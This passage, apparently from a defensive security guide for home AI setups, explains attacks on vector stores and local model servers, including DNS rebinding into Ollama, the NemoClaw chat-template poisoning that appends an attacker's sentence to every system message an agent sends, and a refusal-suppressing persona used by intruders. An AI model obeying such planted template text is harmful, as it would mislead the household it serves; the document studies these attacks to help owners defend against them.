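Feng and colleagues propose replacing document embeddings with embeddings of questions. In their system, SHAQ, a language model writes questions that each document could answer, and the system keeps ten varied ones, called "shadow queries". Only the embeddings of these questions go to the provider, in shuffled order, with a separate list that links each one to its document. For the boiler warranty, one shadow query might be "How long does the boiler guarantee last?" A thief who inverts its embedding gets that question, not the warranty's wording.

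The researchers ran vec2text on ten collections of texts cut to 32 tokens. Reconstructions shared 91 percent of their words with the original documents with no defence, 40 percent with Gaussian noise and 27 percent with SHAQ (averages on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score). An attacker who knew about SHAQ and tried to reconstruct each document from all ten questions reached 34 percent. The comparison overstates how well noise protects embeddings, because it used vec2text without a denoiser.

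The ten questions together contained between 48 and 80 percent of the document's words, depending on the collection. For a family's papers, word overlap can understate how much a question reveals. For example, "When is Dad's next heart scan?" shares few words with a hospital letter but reveals its most important information.

SHAQ changed the ranking score by between −0.075 and +0.038, so search stayed usable. The household would have to store 400,000 embeddings, about 1.2 gigabytes, and run a language model on every chunk. The researchers used a model with 32 billion parameters. At ten seconds per chunk, this step would take more than four and a half days.

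The owner's questions remain exposed. To search a remote index, the laptop has to send each question's embedding, and vec2text recovers short questions best.

### Searching encrypted embeddings

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the owner can read, so a provider could score chunks without seeing the embeddings or the question. Yoon and colleagues consider cryptographic methods too slow for running a large language model in real time, but this doesn't rule out encrypted search, because scoring 40,000 embeddings is a far smaller job. Each multiplication is still much slower than on ordinary numbers, and the household would accept that delay to outsource a calculation its laptop can do almost instantly.

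### Vector databases that answer strangers

The most important protections for a local store are ordinary ones, such as requiring a login, and owners often leave them off. Chroma does not require a login by default, according to its documentation, which UpGuard quotes. In April 2025, UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases on the open internet, and 406 of them returned data to anyone who queried them. Most held little beyond experiments. One contained customer-support chats, and another, according to UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us*, leaked personal data about designers who work with the software company Canva. A stranger who can write to an open database can also replace its documents, poisoning retrieval without having to get the owner to add a malicious file.

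Requiring a login does not always keep attackers out. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) describes a flaw in Chroma's Python server, CVE-2026-45829, that lets someone without a password run code on the machine. In a request to create a collection, an attacker can name an embedding model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and permit that model's files to run code. The server downloaded the model and ran its code before checking the login, then refused the request, so the attack looked like a failed call. By then, the attacker's code could read everything the server could, including the stored chunks and any keys.

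Of the exposed Chroma servers that Tonglet found, 73 percent ran a version in the affected range. Some may have been safe, because Chroma also has a Rust server without the flaw. Tonglet's employer, HiddenLayer, first reported the problem in February 2026, tried three more times to reach the developers and published in May, when there was still no fix. In September, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) recorded a related flaw that lets a logged-in user with permission to change collections run code. It lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version, so an owner should check for a later release.

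Separate accounts on one server may not keep family members out of each other's data either. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) reports that the Python server's older interface doesn't pass the permission check any information about whose data a request concerns. Someone with a valid login can therefore access another user's collections, and the server's owner cannot disable the interface.

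These flaws affect the Chroma server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, on the same permission flaw, distinguishes products that run the server from products that only use Chroma as a library and open the store's files directly. A store without a server has no port to attack. Owners may need to check which kind they have, since Chroma can be installed as part of another program. OSV, for example, lists Chroma 1.5.9 as a component of one packaged edition of Open WebUI.

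### Matching the protection to where the store goes

If an embedding store never leaves the laptop, the owner should encrypt the whole disk and let the indexing program open the store through a library rather than run a separate server. If the store needs a server, the server should listen only on the loopback address and require a login. File permissions can keep out other accounts on the laptop, but a malicious program running under the owner's account can read whatever the owner can. Adding noise to the embeddings would make search slightly worse and protect nothing, because the store also contains the text.

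If a provider syncs the store, the owner should encrypt the text and embeddings together before uploading them and keep the key on their own devices. Each device can download the 187-megabyte store, decrypt it and search it locally. The provider then learns only the size of the store and when it changes. Encrypting the store in pieces avoids uploading all of it again each time a letter is added.

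If the provider has to run the search itself, the household should upload only documents it would let the provider read. Gaussian noise is easy to add, but given DAEI, it does not justify uploading anything more sensitive.

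## Who can reach a local model server

Like an open Chroma database, Ollama requires no password and answers every request that reaches its port, so the safety of the household's model server depends on which machines and programs can reach it. By default, only programs on the laptop can. Owners often extend access so that a container or phone can use the server, and a web page can sometimes reach it through the laptop's browser.

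### Ports, loopback and the missing password

A port is a number that lets many network programs share one machine. A program listens on an address and a port, and the operating system passes it whatever arrives there. By default, Ollama listens on port 11434 of the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach, so other devices on the home network, such as a television, can't connect to it.

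Leaving out the password is convenient because a notes app, a code editor and the agent can all use the model without each needing a key. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that anyone who can reach the port can also download, copy and create models. Someone who can use the household's model can therefore also replace it.

### How owners open the server

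Owners often open the server to the network because they run the agent in a container for safety. A container packages a program with its own files and its own network, including its own loopback address, so the agent's request to 127.0.0.1 stays inside the container and doesn't reach Ollama outside it. The quick fix is to set OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network interface. Ollama's instructions for NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package for running agents, give that value as an example for owners who use a container or WSL2, the Linux environment in Windows. The same setting lets a family member use the model from a phone.

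Running Ollama itself in Docker, a popular container program, can also open the port. According to Cornelißen, the example command in Ollama's documentation makes the port available on all interfaces, and Docker routes the traffic past ufw, a common Linux firewall, so the port stays open even if the owner blocks it in ufw. Putting 127.0.0.1 before the port number in the Docker command fixes this, although before Docker 28.0.0 other machines on the same network segment could still reach the port.

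Changing Ollama's listening address to 0.0.0.0 opens it to other devices on the same network, such as a television or a guest's laptop at home, or other customers' laptops on a café's Wi-Fi. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes this change as all it takes to put Ollama on the public internet, which is true of a rented server with a public address. A home router normally drops incoming connections, but an owner who forwards the port to use the model from work opens the server to the internet too.

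### Why counts of exposed servers differ

Published counts of local model servers reachable from the internet range from under 8,000 to over 300,000. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, scanned for Ollama, and Cornelißen reports a scan by Rapid7. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) gives a count by Mysterium VPN, which found that only 2 percent of the endpoints had an HTTP login. The highest count appears in *Ollama Out of Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak*, a summary of flaws in Ollama.

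| Reported by | What the number covers | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen persistently | 293 days | About 23,000 |
| Cornelißen | Open Ollama servers | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| Paganini | Exposed AI endpoints | Published September 2026 | 36,769 |
| *Ollama Out of Bounds Read Vulnerability* | Servers said to be affected by the flaws | 2026 | Over 300,000 |

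The length of the scan explains much of the gap. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of its hosts, about 63,000, exactly once. Many home connections also change their internet address, so a scan that identifies hosts by address would count one laptop several times. Hosts seen more than 100 times made up 13 percent of the total but produced nearly 76 percent of the sightings. The 23,000 figure is a better guide than 175,108 to the number of servers open at a given moment.

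Rapid7's one-day count is still only a third of that, but the two teams scanned at different times and may have used different tests for an open server. The lower number isn't good evidence that owners have become more careful, because Censys found that the number of exposed AI tools of all kinds rose by more than 60 percent in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*). The 300,000 figure is the least useful for judging exposure, since a server can have a flaw even if strangers can't reach it.

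The number of these servers in homes is also unclear. SentinelLABS places 56 percent of the hosts in its data on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. With a different grouping, telecom and residential networks account for 32 percent, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Between 16 and 19 percent of the hosts fit no category.

Tool calling means that a model can write a request for a tool in the right format, but the program that called the model, such as an agent, has to carry it out. More than 48 percent of the hosts SentinelLABS studied advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS interprets this as the ability to run code and use other systems, which overstates what a bare Ollama server can do. A stranger who connects to the household's port 11434 can get the model to write tool requests, but the connection doesn't give them access to the agent's mailbox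 or the vector store, which are not behind that port. To reach those, the stranger has to change what the model sends to the agent.

### What intruders do with an open server

Rapid7 found signs of earlier visitors in the lists of installed models on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8 percent. A server can appear in several rows of this table.

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
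| Models loaded from a bare IP address | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| Names such as gpt-4o or claude-3-opus, probably on small models | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as the system's password file | 55 |

Most of these traces look like tests. When a server downloads a model from an intruder's address, the intruder learns that the server accepts commands and can connect to the outside. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had probably not looked at the list in months. The file paths on 55 servers show that someone wanted passwords and keys, but not that they got them. The famous model names are weaker evidence, because owners sometimes rename a local model to suit a program that expects one of those names.

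The 54.8 percent could also be too low, because an intruder can delete an entry, and an intruder who only uses the installed models doesn't add any.

Honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do, show how intruders use the models. *Bring Your Own Agent*, a report by Zenity Labs, describes three separate operators who used the lab's honeypots to power attack tools between March and May 2026. The operators supplied the tools and needed only a model to direct them. Two ran automated programs for breaking into systems. The third ran a coding agent with a persona meant to suppress the model's refusals, and used it to help reverse-engineer websites.

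Sysdig, another security company, describes an attacker who connected a similar tool to an open Ollama server. Such tools call a model many times, and on a home server the attacker can do this without paying or reaching a quota.

HackingPassion's *Ollama 175000 Servers Exposed* describes a marketplace that sells stolen access for 40 to 60 percent less than normal prices. It also reports that the company GreyNoise counted 91,000 sessions on decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign sent 80,000 requests in 11 days, so these totals may reflect a few very busy scanners more than many thieves.

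The owner may not notice the theft on the electricity bill, because a laptop that draws an extra 100 watts day and night uses an extra 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as a few loads of washing. Slow answers and a fan that never stops are more likely signs. The loss can be larger if the owner has signed Ollama in to its cloud service, because an intruder could then use the paid account through the local port. Rapid7 found that 79 percent of the open servers listed at least one cloud model, but it did not test how many were signed in. Owners who use only local models can turn off the cloud features by setting OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD to 1.

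### How a web page reaches a server that is not on the internet

None of those scans would find the household's laptop if Ollama listened only on the home network, but a web page open in the laptop's browser can still try to reach Ollama.

Browsers limit this with the same-origin policy. A page's script may freely read replies only from its own origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port that the page came from. If the script sends a request to another origin, the browser checks whether the server permits the page to read the reply. To help the server decide, the request can carry a Host header, which gives the name the script used to address the server, and an Origin header, which gives the page's origin.

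Ollama accepts a Host header only if it contains a local name, such as localhost. It accepts an Origin header if the origin is on an approved list or matches the Host header.

DNS rebinding works because the same-origin policy compares names, not machines. DNS translates names into network addresses, and whoever owns a domain decides which address its name translates to. Suppose the laptop's owner opens a page on an attacker's domain. The name first leads to the attacker's server, which delivers the page on port 11434. The attacker then switches the name to 127.0.0.1, so when the page's script next contacts the same name and port, the request goes to the Ollama server on the laptop. The origin hasn't changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply.

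Both headers contain the attacker's domain, so they match and the request passes the Origin check. The Host check rejects it because that domain isn't a local name. Ollama added the Host check after the security company NCC Group reported a rebinding flaw in 2024, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). But Ollama skips the check whenever it listens on an address other than loopback, possibly because other devices can use names for the laptop that Ollama can't determine.

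### NemoClaw: from a web page to the agent's instructions

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*. NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox that restricts its access to files, the network and other programs. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) shows how one visit to a web page could still change the agent's behaviour through a flaw, CVE-2026-65105.

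NemoClaw's sandbox runs in a Docker container, so the agent could not reach an Ollama server on the laptop's loopback address. NemoClaw therefore started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which turned off the Host check and left the server open to DNS rebinding. It also opened the port to every device on the local network, and those devices could connect directly, without going through a web page. During installation, NemoClaw reported that it was using Ollama on "localhost:11434". This was accurate, but the owner could not tell from it that other machines could connect.

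A page with access to the port could delete models, fill the disk with downloads or read the laptop's network name. Itach and Luz also tried to influence the agent, first by storing a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with the model. This affected people who chatted with Ollama directly, but not OpenClaw, which sends its own system prompt that replaces the stored one.

They then altered the chat template. After an agent sends Ollama a structured list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", Ollama uses the template to turn the list into the single raw text the model reads. The altered template kept the original formatting but added one sentence written by the attacker to the end of every system message. If OpenClaw's system prompt describes a helpful family assistant, the model reads that description followed by, for example, a false account number for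 the heating company.

Replacing the system prompt doesn't help, because the template adds the sentence to the new prompt. The model's name and size stay the same. The template is stored with the model, outside the sandbox, so the owner could clear the agent's memory or reinstall the agent and still have the attacker's sentence in every conversation. The altered template also affects every other program that uses the model.

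In the demonstration, the agent's replies contained a harmless marker after the visit, which proves that the added text changed the model's output. Itach and Luz did not measure how often a model would obey a harmful instruction planted this way, though models normally give more weight to text in the system message than to text in a document. The Hacker News knew of no real attacks as of 25 August 2026.

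The official severity score doesn't reflect the tampering. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* reproduces the rating, which lists high impact on confidentiality and availability but none on integrity. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) gives the score as 8.1. If integrity impact were also rated high, the standard formula would give 8.8. More practically, an owner who reads only the official description will learn about leaks and crashes, install the update and never check whether someone has altered the model.

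### Which NemoClaw versions are fixed

Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux. But NVIDIA's bulletin, as reported by eSecurity Planet, covers only Linux and lists 0.0.25 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. Neither account lists version 0.0.35 or later as affected.

| Where Ollama runs | Status on 25 August 2026 | NVIDIA's instructions in late November 2026 |
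|---|---|---|
| macOS or Linux | Fixed in 0.0.35, according to Luz | Ollama on loopback, behind a proxy that requires a token |
| Windows, with NemoClaw in WSL | No fix, only a warning | Ollama on loopback; setup tests the Host check |

On macOS and Linux, Ollama now listens only on loopback. A small proxy on port 11435 accepts connections from the container and the network, and forwards only those that carry a secret token. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* describes an earlier version that let anyone see the list of models without the token. The version in NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama*, the November instructions for running the agent Hermes, no longer allows this.

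The Windows setup took longer to change. On the earlier NVIDIA page, the installer still sets Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 on the Windows side. On the November page, the installer uses 127.0.0.1, sends Ollama a request with a foreign Host header, and continues only if Ollama refuses it. NVIDIA's page doesn't give a version number for the change, so a Windows owner should update, run the setup again and check the listening address. None of these steps repairs a template that someone has already altered.

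### The WebSocket route into OpenClaw's gateway

The NemoClaw attack depended on a server that listened beyond loopback. OpenClaw's gateway listened only on loopback, but web pages could still connect to it because it uses WebSocket. Browsers have traditionally let any page open a WebSocket connection to any address, including 127.0.0.1, so the attacker doesn't need DNS rebinding. The browser sends the page's origin, and the server has to refuse origins it doesn't recognise.

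Oasis Security, Itach and Luz's company, reported such an attack in February 2026 under the name ClawJacked. A page connected to the gateway and guessed its password. The gateway limited failed guesses from other machines but not from the laptop itself, so the page could try hundreds a second. The page then registered as a trusted device, which the gateway approved without asking the owner because the request came from the same machine. Version 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw.

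In CVE-2026-25253, which people sometimes confuse with ClawJacked, the connection went the opposite way, from OpenClaw's control page to the attacker's server. The page accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it without asking, and sent the owner's access token. An owner who clicked a malicious link therefore gave the attacker the token. Version 2026.1.29 fixed this.

ClawJacked gave an attacker more power than the NemoClaw flaw did, because the gateway controls the agent and its tools directly. With the NemoClaw flaw, an attacker who alters a template has to wait for the owner to use the agent, and the attack works only if the model follows the planted text. But the altered template stays in place after the page is closed, and it doesn't add a device to the gateway's list.

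### Which defence stops which attacker

| Defence | Stranger on the internet | Device on the home network | Web page in the owner's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on loopback | Stops it | Stops it | Not by itself |
| Host check | No effect | No effect | Stops DNS rebinding |
| Origin check | No effect | No effect | Stops ordinary requests and WebSockets, but not rebinding |
| Long random token | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, unless the token leaks |
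| Firewall | Stops it, if Docker doesn't bypass it | Only if the rule covers the home network | No effect |
| Private network such as WireGuard | Stops it, if the port is closed elsewhere | Stops it, if the port is closed elsewhere | No effect |
| Browser limits | No effect | No effect | Usually stops it or asks the owner |

Host and Origin checks work only against requests from browsers, because a browser sets those headers accurately and a page's script can't change them. A program on the guest's laptop can write "localhost" in the Host header.

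A token works against all three attackers if it is long and random. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker can try 100,000 common passwords in under two minutes. NemoClaw's token is 24 random bytes, which allows 2¹⁹² (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possibilities. Ollama doesn't check tokens on its local port, so the owner needs to put a proxy in front of it that does. Cornelißen warns that the nginx proxy example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the owner has to add the login. Without a login, the proxy can make Ollama less secure, because it typically replaces the Host header with a local name, which lets every stranger's request pass Ollama's check of that header.

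Browser makers have begun to restrict web pages' access to local servers. Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome has asked the user for permission before a public website can contact the local network or the machine itself. Chrome checks the address it is connecting to, so pointing a domain name at a local address doesn't evade the restriction. At first the restriction did not cover WebSocket connections, which ClawJacked used. Luz's team tested the NemoClaw attack in Firefox, so it isn't known whether Chrome would have stopped it. People in a household and their guests may also use different browsers, and someone who sees Chrome's prompt may click "Allow".

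Using the model from a phone takes more care. WireGuard creates a private network between chosen devices, each with its own cryptographic key, and doesn't respond to unknown devices. If Ollama listened on the laptop's WireGuard address, it would skip the Host check because that isn't a loopback address, and a page in the laptop's browser could try DNS rebinding against it. It's safer to leave Ollama on loopback and run a token-checking proxy on the WireGuard address. The phone then needs both a known key and the token, and the router doesn't have to forward port 11434.

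As with the vector store, none of this keeps out a malicious program that runs under the owner's account.

### Checking the address and the template

On Linux, `ss -ltn` lists the addresses on which programs are listening. On macOS, `lsof -nP -iTCP:11434 -sTCP:LISTEN` does this for Ollama's port, and on Windows, `netstat -an` lists all ports. If the entry is `127.0.0.1:11434`, Ollama is listening only on the loopback interface. If the address is `0.0.0.0`, `*` or `[::]`, it is listening on all interfaces.

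The owner can confirm the result from outside the laptop by entering its home network address and the port number in the browser of a phone on the same network. If Ollama responds, it would also respond to the television. To test for exposure to the internet, Cornelißen suggests querying the home's public address from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection. Even if that query gets no response, the server may still be reachable through IPv6, another port or a tunnel.

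The command `ollama list` shows the installed models. Names that contain an IP address, or words such as "beacon" or "probe", suggest that an outsider has accessed the server, and the owner should not start such a model. If nobody in the household can explain an entry, Rapid7 advises treating the whole machine as compromised. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting it and saving the logs, then using a clean device to change any passwords and keys it held, and setting up the server from scratch.

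An altered template doesn't show up in that list. To detect one, the owner needs a copy to compare against, ideally from just after the download. `ollama show --modelfile`, followed by the model's name, prints the template along with the model's stored system prompt and settings. The owner can save this output outside the AI system's folders, then run the command again after a suspicious event and compare the two versions. An owner without a saved copy can download the same model on another computer and compare the template there. Publishers sometimes correct their templates, so a difference may be innocent, and the owner has to read the changed lines. A plain-English instruction to the model needs an explanation. The comparison won't reveal hidden instructions that were already in the publisher's copy. Deleting the model and downloading it again should restore the publisher's template, but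 the owner has to close the port first, or the next visitor can alter it again.

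## Flaws in the software that loads and serves models

Keeping Ollama on the loopback address blocks requests from other computers, but the owner still loads model files made by strangers. A model file consists mostly of numbers, preceded by a header that says how many there are and where they are in the file. If the header is false and the model server doesn't check it, loading the file can crash the server or run an attacker's code.

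### Why a model file is untrusted input

Ollama and llama.cpp load models in a format called GGUF, which stores a model's learned numbers in tensors, grids with one or more dimensions. A directory near the start of the file lists each tensor's number of dimensions, size along each dimension, number format and offset (the position where its data begins). Whoever made the file chose these values, and the loading program uses them to work out how much memory to reserve and how far to read.

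The core of llama.cpp is written in C and C++, memory-unsafe languages in which a program can read or write past the end of its reserved memory unless the programmer adds a check. In 2024, the security research group Cisco Talos described a simple case in which llama.cpp reserved space for four tensor dimensions but took the number of dimensions from the model file. If a file declared five, the program wrote the fifth over whatever came next in memory.

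Sometimes a program checks a tensor's size but calculates that size incorrectly. If it stores sizes in a single byte, which can hold 0 to 255, the count for a 16 × 17 tensor wraps round from 272 to 16, and the tensor passes a size check it should fail. Real programs use far larger counters, but an attacker can still overflow them by declaring larger dimensions. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298* describes such a flaw in llama.cpp, fixed in build b7824.

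*LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu, 2026) classified 60 published flaws in four programs that run models locally. Malicious model files were involved in 25 of the 60, including 23 of the 30 flaws in llama.cpp and Ollama. These counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look. Sites that host models scan uploads for hidden code, but Sen and colleagues point out that a file can pass such a scan and still contain a false size.

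Much of Ollama is written in Go, a memory-safe language that normally stops a program before it reads outside its memory, so the same false values cause a crash instead. In one test, a 48-byte file crashed Ollama 0.17.0. The file declared a text length so large that Ollama's code misread it as a negative number. The negative length passed the check for overly long text because it was below the limit, and Go halted the program when it tried to use the value.

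### Bleeding Llama: reading past the end of the data

Programmers can bypass Go's protection with a package called "unsafe", which lets them handle memory directly for speed. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw (CVE-2026-7482, severity 9.1), writes in its technical report *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the leak occurred in the only place where Ollama used this package.

Ollama can convert a model's numbers to another format when it builds a new model from an uploaded file. Owners use this to shrink a model, for example by storing each number in two bytes instead of four. To convert a tensor, Ollama multiplied its declared dimensions and read that many numbers without checking that the file contained them.

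Suppose a file declares a 3 × 4 tensor, whose 12 numbers should take 24 bytes at two bytes each, but supplies only four numbers, which take 8 bytes. Ollama reads those 8 bytes and then the next 16 bytes of its memory. If those 16 bytes hold part of a recent prompt, they might contain the 16 characters "heart scan 3 May".

Ollama then wrote everything it had read into the new model file. Most conversions round the numbers, which would garble the stolen text, but a conversion to a more precise format loses nothing. The attacker could then get the file off the machine using Ollama's feature for uploading models to an online registry. Ollama took the registry's address from the model's name, so it accepted an attacker's server as the destination. The whole attack needed three requests and no password.

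Cyera's demonstration file declared a million numbers. At two bytes each, they cover about 2 megabytes of memory, enough for the text of 1,250 of the household's chunks. The leaked memory contained other users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables, which are settings, often including keys, that a program receives when it starts. Each of the household's prompts also contains five retrieved chunks, so a leak could expose passages from bank letters to someone who never accessed the vector store.

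The attack works only if the attacker can reach the server's port. If the owner converted such a file themselves, the stray memory would presumably end up in a model file on the laptop and stay there unless they shared it. A web page that reached an unpatched Ollama by DNS rebinding, as in the NemoClaw attack, could probably have sent the same three requests.

Cyera's advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that the fixed version compares the declared number of elements with the actual size of the data before converting anything. Ollama had proposed the fix in February, more than two months before the flaw became public. An owner whose port was reachable before the update should replace any keys that were in Ollama's environment.

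### The empty tensor in llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp includes an optional RPC (remote procedure call) server, which lets one machine do part of the calculation for a model running on another. It listens on port 50052 and has no login. A household with one laptop has no use for it, though someone might start it on an old gaming PC to help run a model too large for the laptop.

The machine directing the work sends requests to copy tensors to particular memory addresses. The RPC server has to check that each address lies within the memory it reserved for tensors. If that memory covers addresses 1,000 to 1,999, a request to copy 50 bytes to address 900 should fail. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the server skipped the check if the destination tensor had zero elements.

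The server skipped the range check for empty tensors, perhaps because they occupy no memory and so can't extend outside the permitted range. But it still copied data to their addresses, evidently using the source tensor's size to decide how much to copy. An attacker could therefore overwrite memory outside the range and crash the server or run code on it. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make such attacks harder, but according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), attackers can get the starting addresses from the server itself.

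Faisal rates the severity at 9.8, while ThreatRoundup rates it at 9.3 on version 4.0 of the scale. The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657. Build b12658 fixed it on 24 November 2026, two days before it became public. Faisal knew of no attacks.

This was the RPC server's third critical flaw in about five weeks, and similar ones go back years. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) records one that let a client write to arbitrary addresses. An earlier flaw from 2026 closely resembles the one from November. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, the server skipped all bounds checks on a tensor if the field identifying its memory buffer was 0. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) notes that the fix rejected that one value and left other fields unchecked. Someone reported the unchecked fields, but the project's issue tracker automatically closed the report for inactivity.

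The maintainers call the RPC server "fragile and insecure" in their documentation and warn against running it on an open network. Given this history, installing the latest build is not enough to justify turning the server on.

### The ten flaws presented at DEF CON 34

*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), presented at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August, describes ten other flaws in llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach examined the code that reads GGUF files, the code that connects llama.cpp to Android apps, and llama-server, the web server that comes with llama.cpp.

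Two of the ten affect llama-server only if the owner has set `--sleep-idle-seconds`, which unloads the model after a period without requests. The option is tempting on a laptop because it frees memory for other programs. The flaw depends on timing:

1. A request arrives, and llama-server confirms that the model is loaded.
2. While it is still processing a long request, the idle timer runs out and another part of the program releases the model's memory.
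3. The first part goes on to look up the model's vocabulary at the old address, which may now hold something else.

Programmers call this mistake a use-after-free. An attacker tries to fill the released memory with their own text so that llama-server treats it as part of the model.

VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492-b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* describes the first of these flaws as letting attackers run arbitrary code, but the demonstration did not go that far. On Linux, Tokarev and Itach made the server read from an address they controlled about once in 100 attempts. They say that running code would also require finding where the program is in memory. They found the same approach much harder on macOS. The severity score of 9.2 therefore reflects what an attacker might achieve, and a crash is more likely.

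On Android, they did run code. The flaw was in sample code that many app developers had copied. This code could release the model's memory while the model was still working, for example when the user left the chat screen. llama.cpp removed the sample in December 2025, but apps that include it keep the flaw until their developers replace the code. This matters if anyone in the household runs a model on a phone.

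Five of the ten flaws, including both idle-sleep flaws, were still unfixed in build b9445 on 1 June 2026. The researchers published their own patches after the project closed several of their reports without fixing the flaws. VulnCheck's advisory lists b9060 as the latest affected build, but that was the newest build at the time, so later builds aren't necessarily safe.

### Open port or bad file

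| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Possible result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding Llama | Access to Ollama's port | Leaked prompts and keys | Available |
| Empty tensor (CVE-2026-137567) | Access to the RPC server's port | Crash or code execution | b12658 |
| Idle sleep (two flaws) | Access to llama-server's port, with idle sleep on | Crash, possibly code execution | None in b9445 |
| Output rules (CVE-2026-137057) | Access to llama-server's port | Server hangs and runs out of memory | b12604 |
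| Wrapped size (CVE-2026-33298) | A bad model file | Failed memory checks | b7824 |
| Negative length | A bad model file | Ollama crashes | None in 0.17.0 |
| Restoring saved model state (CVE-2026-43629) | A bad saved-state file | Memory corruption | None in b9445 |

An open port also exposes the server to some of the flaws triggered by bad model files, because anyone who can reach Ollama can upload one. Sen and colleagues delivered their 48-byte file this way. Closing the port doesn't help if the owner downloads the bad file themselves.

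Ordinary requests need the same checks as files. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a llama-server request setting that should never be negative. The server didn't check for negative values, and one could make it write outside its memory.

### Hardening the server process

The household loses almost nothing by turning off optional services, and doing so also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. The owner should never start the RPC server and should leave idle sleep off, although some memory then stays occupied. The owner can't turn off the GGUF parser, because every model passes through it.

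Running the model server under its own account limits the damage from a successful attack. The account needs access to the model files and the graphics card, but not to the owner's documents, mail or vector store. The owner should also give each key only to the program that uses it. If the owner sets an OpenAI key in a terminal and then starts Ollama from the same terminal, Ollama receives the key too.

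Neither step would have protected the prompts in Bleeding Llama, because the server has to hold them in memory to answer them. An attacker who runs code in the server can also change the model's replies, and the household's agent may act on the changed replies. Blocking the server's outgoing connections except during downloads would have stopped the upload in Bleeding Llama, but it would not stop an attacker from changing replies.

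Fuzzing, a job for developers, means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. *Root Cause*, a researcher's account of llama.cpp's RPC server, notes that the project's fuzzing programs in OSS-Fuzz, a service for testing open-source software, didn't cover that server, although testing it locally looked easy. Sen and colleagues used a more targeted method, building test inputs from the patterns of known flaws. Their 33 tests took about four minutes and found seven new flaws in llama.cpp, Ollama and LocalAI, another local model server.

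Their tool mainly looks for crashes, so it could miss a leak like Bleeding Llama, in which the server keeps running and produces an ordinary-looking file. Developers can catch such leaks by fuzzing with a memory checker. The idle-sleep flaws are harder to find by fuzzing because they occur only when two events overlap. Tokarev and Itach found them by reading the code.

A memory-safe parser usually turns a possible break-in into a crash, after which the owner can restart the server, but it still needs to check the values in a file. A Go parser used by LocalAI tried to reserve memory for more than 4 billion entries because a file declared that many, and the operating system killed the server. llama.cpp had already fixed a flaw involving the same field. Go's memory safety also doesn't cover all of Ollama. hack.lu's *Lethal Language Models*, the summary of a 2025 conference talk, describes using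 a flaw in Ollama's handling of GGUF files to execute code.

Most repairs to a parser are much smaller than a rewrite. Sen and colleagues found that the fixes for memory corruption were often a single check on one field or a limit on how much memory the program could reserve. Installing updates promptly therefore closes many of these holes at little risk to the owner's setup, provided the project has accepted the bug report and written the fix.

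An owner who installed llama.cpp directly can run `llama-server --version` and compare the build number with the fixed builds in the table. Many households instead use llama.cpp through another program. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* lists LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the programs built on it, and their users have to wait until each developer adopts the fixed build.

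## Update channels that are insecure or out of date

A patched version of llama.cpp or Ollama protects the household only once the laptop is running it. New versions arrive through an update channel, which an attacker can use to deliver a malicious program. A fix can also get held up in the channel while the owner believes the software is current.

### What an updater does

Most updaters go through five steps, though some stage the file before they verify it:

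1. Check: the updater asks the developer's server whether a newer version exists.
2. Download: it fetches the installer.
3. Verify: it tests whether the installer is genuine.
4. Stage: it keeps the installer in a folder until a convenient moment.
5. Run: it starts the installer, often the next time the program opens.

Encryption in transit, the "s" in https, protects the first two steps. It proves that the laptop is talking to a server with a valid certificate for the right domain name, and that nobody changed the data on the way. It does not detect whether an intruder has already replaced the installer on that server.

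The developer signs the installer with a private key, and the updater checks the signature with the matching public key, which it already has. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, whichever server it came from. It doesn't prove that the file is harmless or the newest version.

### Ollama for Windows accepted any installer

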